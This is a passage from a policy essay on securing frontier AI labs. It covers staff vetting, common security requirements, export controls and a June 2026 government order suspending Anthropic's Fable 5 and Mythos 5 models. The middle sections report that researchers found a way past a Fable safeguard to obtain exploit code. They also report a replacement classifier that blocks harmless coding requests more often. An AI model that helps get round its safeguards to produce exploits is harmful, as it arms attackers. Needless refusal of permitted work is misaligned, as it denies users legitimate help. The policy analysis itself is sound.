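Companies probably need the state's help most with staff vetting. A Californian employer that pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the applicant ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

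Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which cites his testimony, suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the laboratory only a recommendation about access. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, lists vetting among the kinds of help that agencies may offer to willing AI companies. Congress could also override the state rules for a few sensitive jobs.

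This would let a laboratory use information it could never collect itself. But if the agency rejects a researcher by mistake, she can't see the error to correct it, and the laboratory can't tell whether the agency was careful. A right of appeal to someone outside the agency who is cleared to read the file would reduce this problem.

### Requiring the same minimum from everyone

A developer that hardens its security alone falls behind its rivals. A law that requires all American developers to harden removes this disadvantage among them, provided it delays them all about equally. It also weakens the marginal-risk argument, because a state that fails to steal from one American developer can't simply steal from an unprotected one instead.

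An American law requiring hardening wouldn't bind foreign rivals. Hardening may still be worthwhile if a rival's government steals models, but if it doesn't, hardening only slows American developers down. Some foreign developers would also have little to protect even if the law applied to them. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, publishes its models' weights, so it doesn't need an enclave to keep them secret.

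Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States can regulate AI more at home without stifling competition, as China and European countries do. In 2023, China published rules on releasing models, according to Compliance Week. Those rules weaken the claim that only American companies would face regulation, but a rule about release doesn't slow research the way an air gap does.

A common minimum also means that a bad requirement slows every developer until somebody changes it, whereas a company can drop a useless control it adopted voluntarily within a month. Fixed costs are a larger burden for small companies, since $30 million is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with $30 billion but 30% for one with $100 million. A requirement that applies only above a capability threshold would spare most small companies.

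Governments can impose conditions without passing a general law by attaching them to something developers want. IAPS recommends a security standard for AI data centres partly because governments could then write it into contracts and export rules.

**Government contracts** bind only companies that want to sell to the government. In February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because it refused to provide a model without guardrails against mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *Fable's Return and Fallout* explains that the Defense Department and its partners could no longer use Anthropic's products. Anthropic still released two new flagship models four months later. A developer that can do without the Pentagon's business can also refuse a security condition it considers too disruptive.

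**Export conditions** reach further because they can apply to American chips in data centres abroad. IAPS expects many centres to be built outside the West, where they will be especially vulnerable. In January 2025, the US government issued a rule that required licences for advanced chips worldwide and placed new controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes. The next administration withdrew the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect. Such a quick reversal makes it hard for developers to plan a building that takes three years to complete.

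The voluntary measures of 2026 still leave a developer that goes first at a disadvantage. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before they release it to other trusted partners. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days. If the review happened after all other preparations, a developer could spend about 60% of that gap waiting, while a rival that declined would lose no time. The delay would be much shorter if the review overlapped with the developer's own tests. The review covers what a model can do to other people's computers, so it wouldn't show whether a state could steal the weights.

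### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards that were supposed to block dangerous requests.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and runs its models, then found a way past one of Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

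At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

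| Date, 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | Disabled for all customers | Disabled for all customers |
| 26 June | Still disabled | Approved for some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and for Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Access restored, with talks about adding more partners |

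The letter didn't explain the danger in any detail, as Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons. He said a trusted partner had shown how to unlock something close to a cyber weapon, Rozenshtein reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

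Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and the flaws it found were minor. When the company later tested other models, several weaker ones, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit.

On Sunday 14 June, more than 100 security experts and company leaders asked the government to reverse the order in an open letter, *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook who now works for an AI security start-up, organised the letter. The signatories argued that models of this class are good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports that they also warned the order could help America's adversaries more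 than it hurt them. The order took a tool away from defenders, while attackers could still use similar ones.

In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Stamos said officials may have been worried about cyberattacks and overreacted to a report they didn't fully understand, or they may have wanted an excuse to punish a company they disliked. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate concern, even if it was disproportionate.

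The public evidence supports the critics' view of how dangerous the Amazon method was, although much of that evidence comes from Anthropic. The order was also poorly suited to the danger. If a trick unlocks a model's hacking capabilities, an American criminal or a foreign agent with an American's account can use it too. The order was based on nationality because the government was using export law, which controls what reaches foreigners.

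The order was unusual even as export law. One of the rules it cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet the order covered foreigners from every country. The department had also advised companies for years that using software over the internet isn't an export if no code or technology is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to say that a user who only reads a model's answers has received the model's technology. One customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued. The government lifted the controls a week later, before any court decision reported here.

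To get Fable back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so customers permanently bear some of the disruption. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quicker warnings about serious misuse, staff for joint projects and computing power for tests.

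### Nationality rules in a mixed workforce

For two weeks, the order barred some Anthropic researchers from using the company's best model. Rozenshtein points out that these researchers might include the people needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. The order didn't specify how licensing would work for a team in which only some people needed a licence.

Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Far fewer would be barred, because citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons under the export rules. But barring even a modest share of researchers can stop a lot of work. If a third of a laboratory's researchers are foreign persons and it has formed teams of five without regard to nationality, about 87% of the teams will lose at least one member.

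A nationality rule is also a crude way to find spies. It excludes a Canadian on a work visa who has no ties to any hostile state, and admits an American citizen whom a foreign service has bribed. Nationality has some relevance, because a state can more easily pressure someone whose family lives within its borders, but an employer can ask about such ties directly.

Just Security recommends that AI laboratories use technology control plans, which defence contractors and chipmakers already use to decide who may see controlled information. Most staff would need only a basic check. People who query unreleased models or test models' knowledge of weapons would also have to disclose foreign contacts and financial ties, and the few who can move model weights or switch off safeguards would face the strictest checks. Laboratories would log what people ask internal models as well as which files they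 open, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

This would confine most of the disruption to a few jobs. Some roles would still need an export licence, which covers one person at a time, and the employee has to stay away from the controlled work until it arrives. Nationals of some partner countries can use exceptions for certain technology, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception, so laboratories might have to keep them out of some weapons tests.

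A broader ban remains possible. According to Just Security, administration officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models before the June executive order, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. Such a ban would slow American laboratories and could send some of their researchers to competitors abroad, including in China.

### Trusting one's own government

Some critics object more to the power behind the June order than to the order itself. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* argues that the United States now in effect licenses AI models, with officials deciding who may use each one. State-owned SL5 data centres would add to that power, because the government would control the buildings that held the most capable models.

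*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the French president warned against building on models that somebody might switch off overnight. It compares relying on these models to relying on GPS. The United States could deny the GPS signal in a crisis, so even its allies spent heavily on their own satellites. A hospital in Lyon that relied on Fable would have lost it under the June order, whatever the motive. Christakis doesn't think the order was a kill switch aimed at Europe, and he may well be right.

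Defenders of state involvement can reply that somebody has to decide when a model is too dangerous, and that the developer has an obvious stake in the decision. Amodei accepted much of this. Two days before the order, he called for compulsory outside testing and for government power to block a model that failed, with protection against political favouritism. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* blames the lack of a federal AI law, which leaves officials to adapt export controls and procurement labels to a purpose they don't fit.

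A law could also set out steps short of a shutdown. Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks both a standard way to assess such risks and proportionate remedies for them. Anthropic had its new classifier ready in less than three weeks, so an order to block the Amazon method by a deadline might have produced the same fix without a shutdown. But Sacks says the government had already asked for a fix and Anthropic had refused. The law would therefore need penalties for missing the deadline, the last of which could be withdrawing the model.

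State involvement can also slow research through reviews, clearances and licences, though how much depends largely on what the state does. Funding new chips or sending warnings takes little of a researcher's time, whereas the June order took away the model she was working with. Predictable rules are less disruptive than equally strict sudden ones because a laboratory can hire, build and arrange its teams in advance.

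A company that gives its government access to help protect against foreign spies also exposes itself to that government, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Under Nevo's plan, the agencies that tested the laboratories would learn how to break into them. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the administration singled out Anthropic because the company had resisted demands to use its models for surveillance and autonomous killing. An agency with such demands could use what it learned from a security test, or threaten to withdraw the clearances of staff who objected.

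The United States and Britain had both reviewed Fable before its release, as CEPA points out, but that cooperation didn't protect Anthropic. Avoiding the government wouldn't have protected it either, since the Commerce Department could send its letter without the company's cooperation. Congress could reduce the danger by keeping security testers separate from the agencies that buy or license models, limiting what testers may do with their findings, and letting companies challenge an order quickly in court. A laboratory would still have to trust those limits to hold when the government badly wanted its model.
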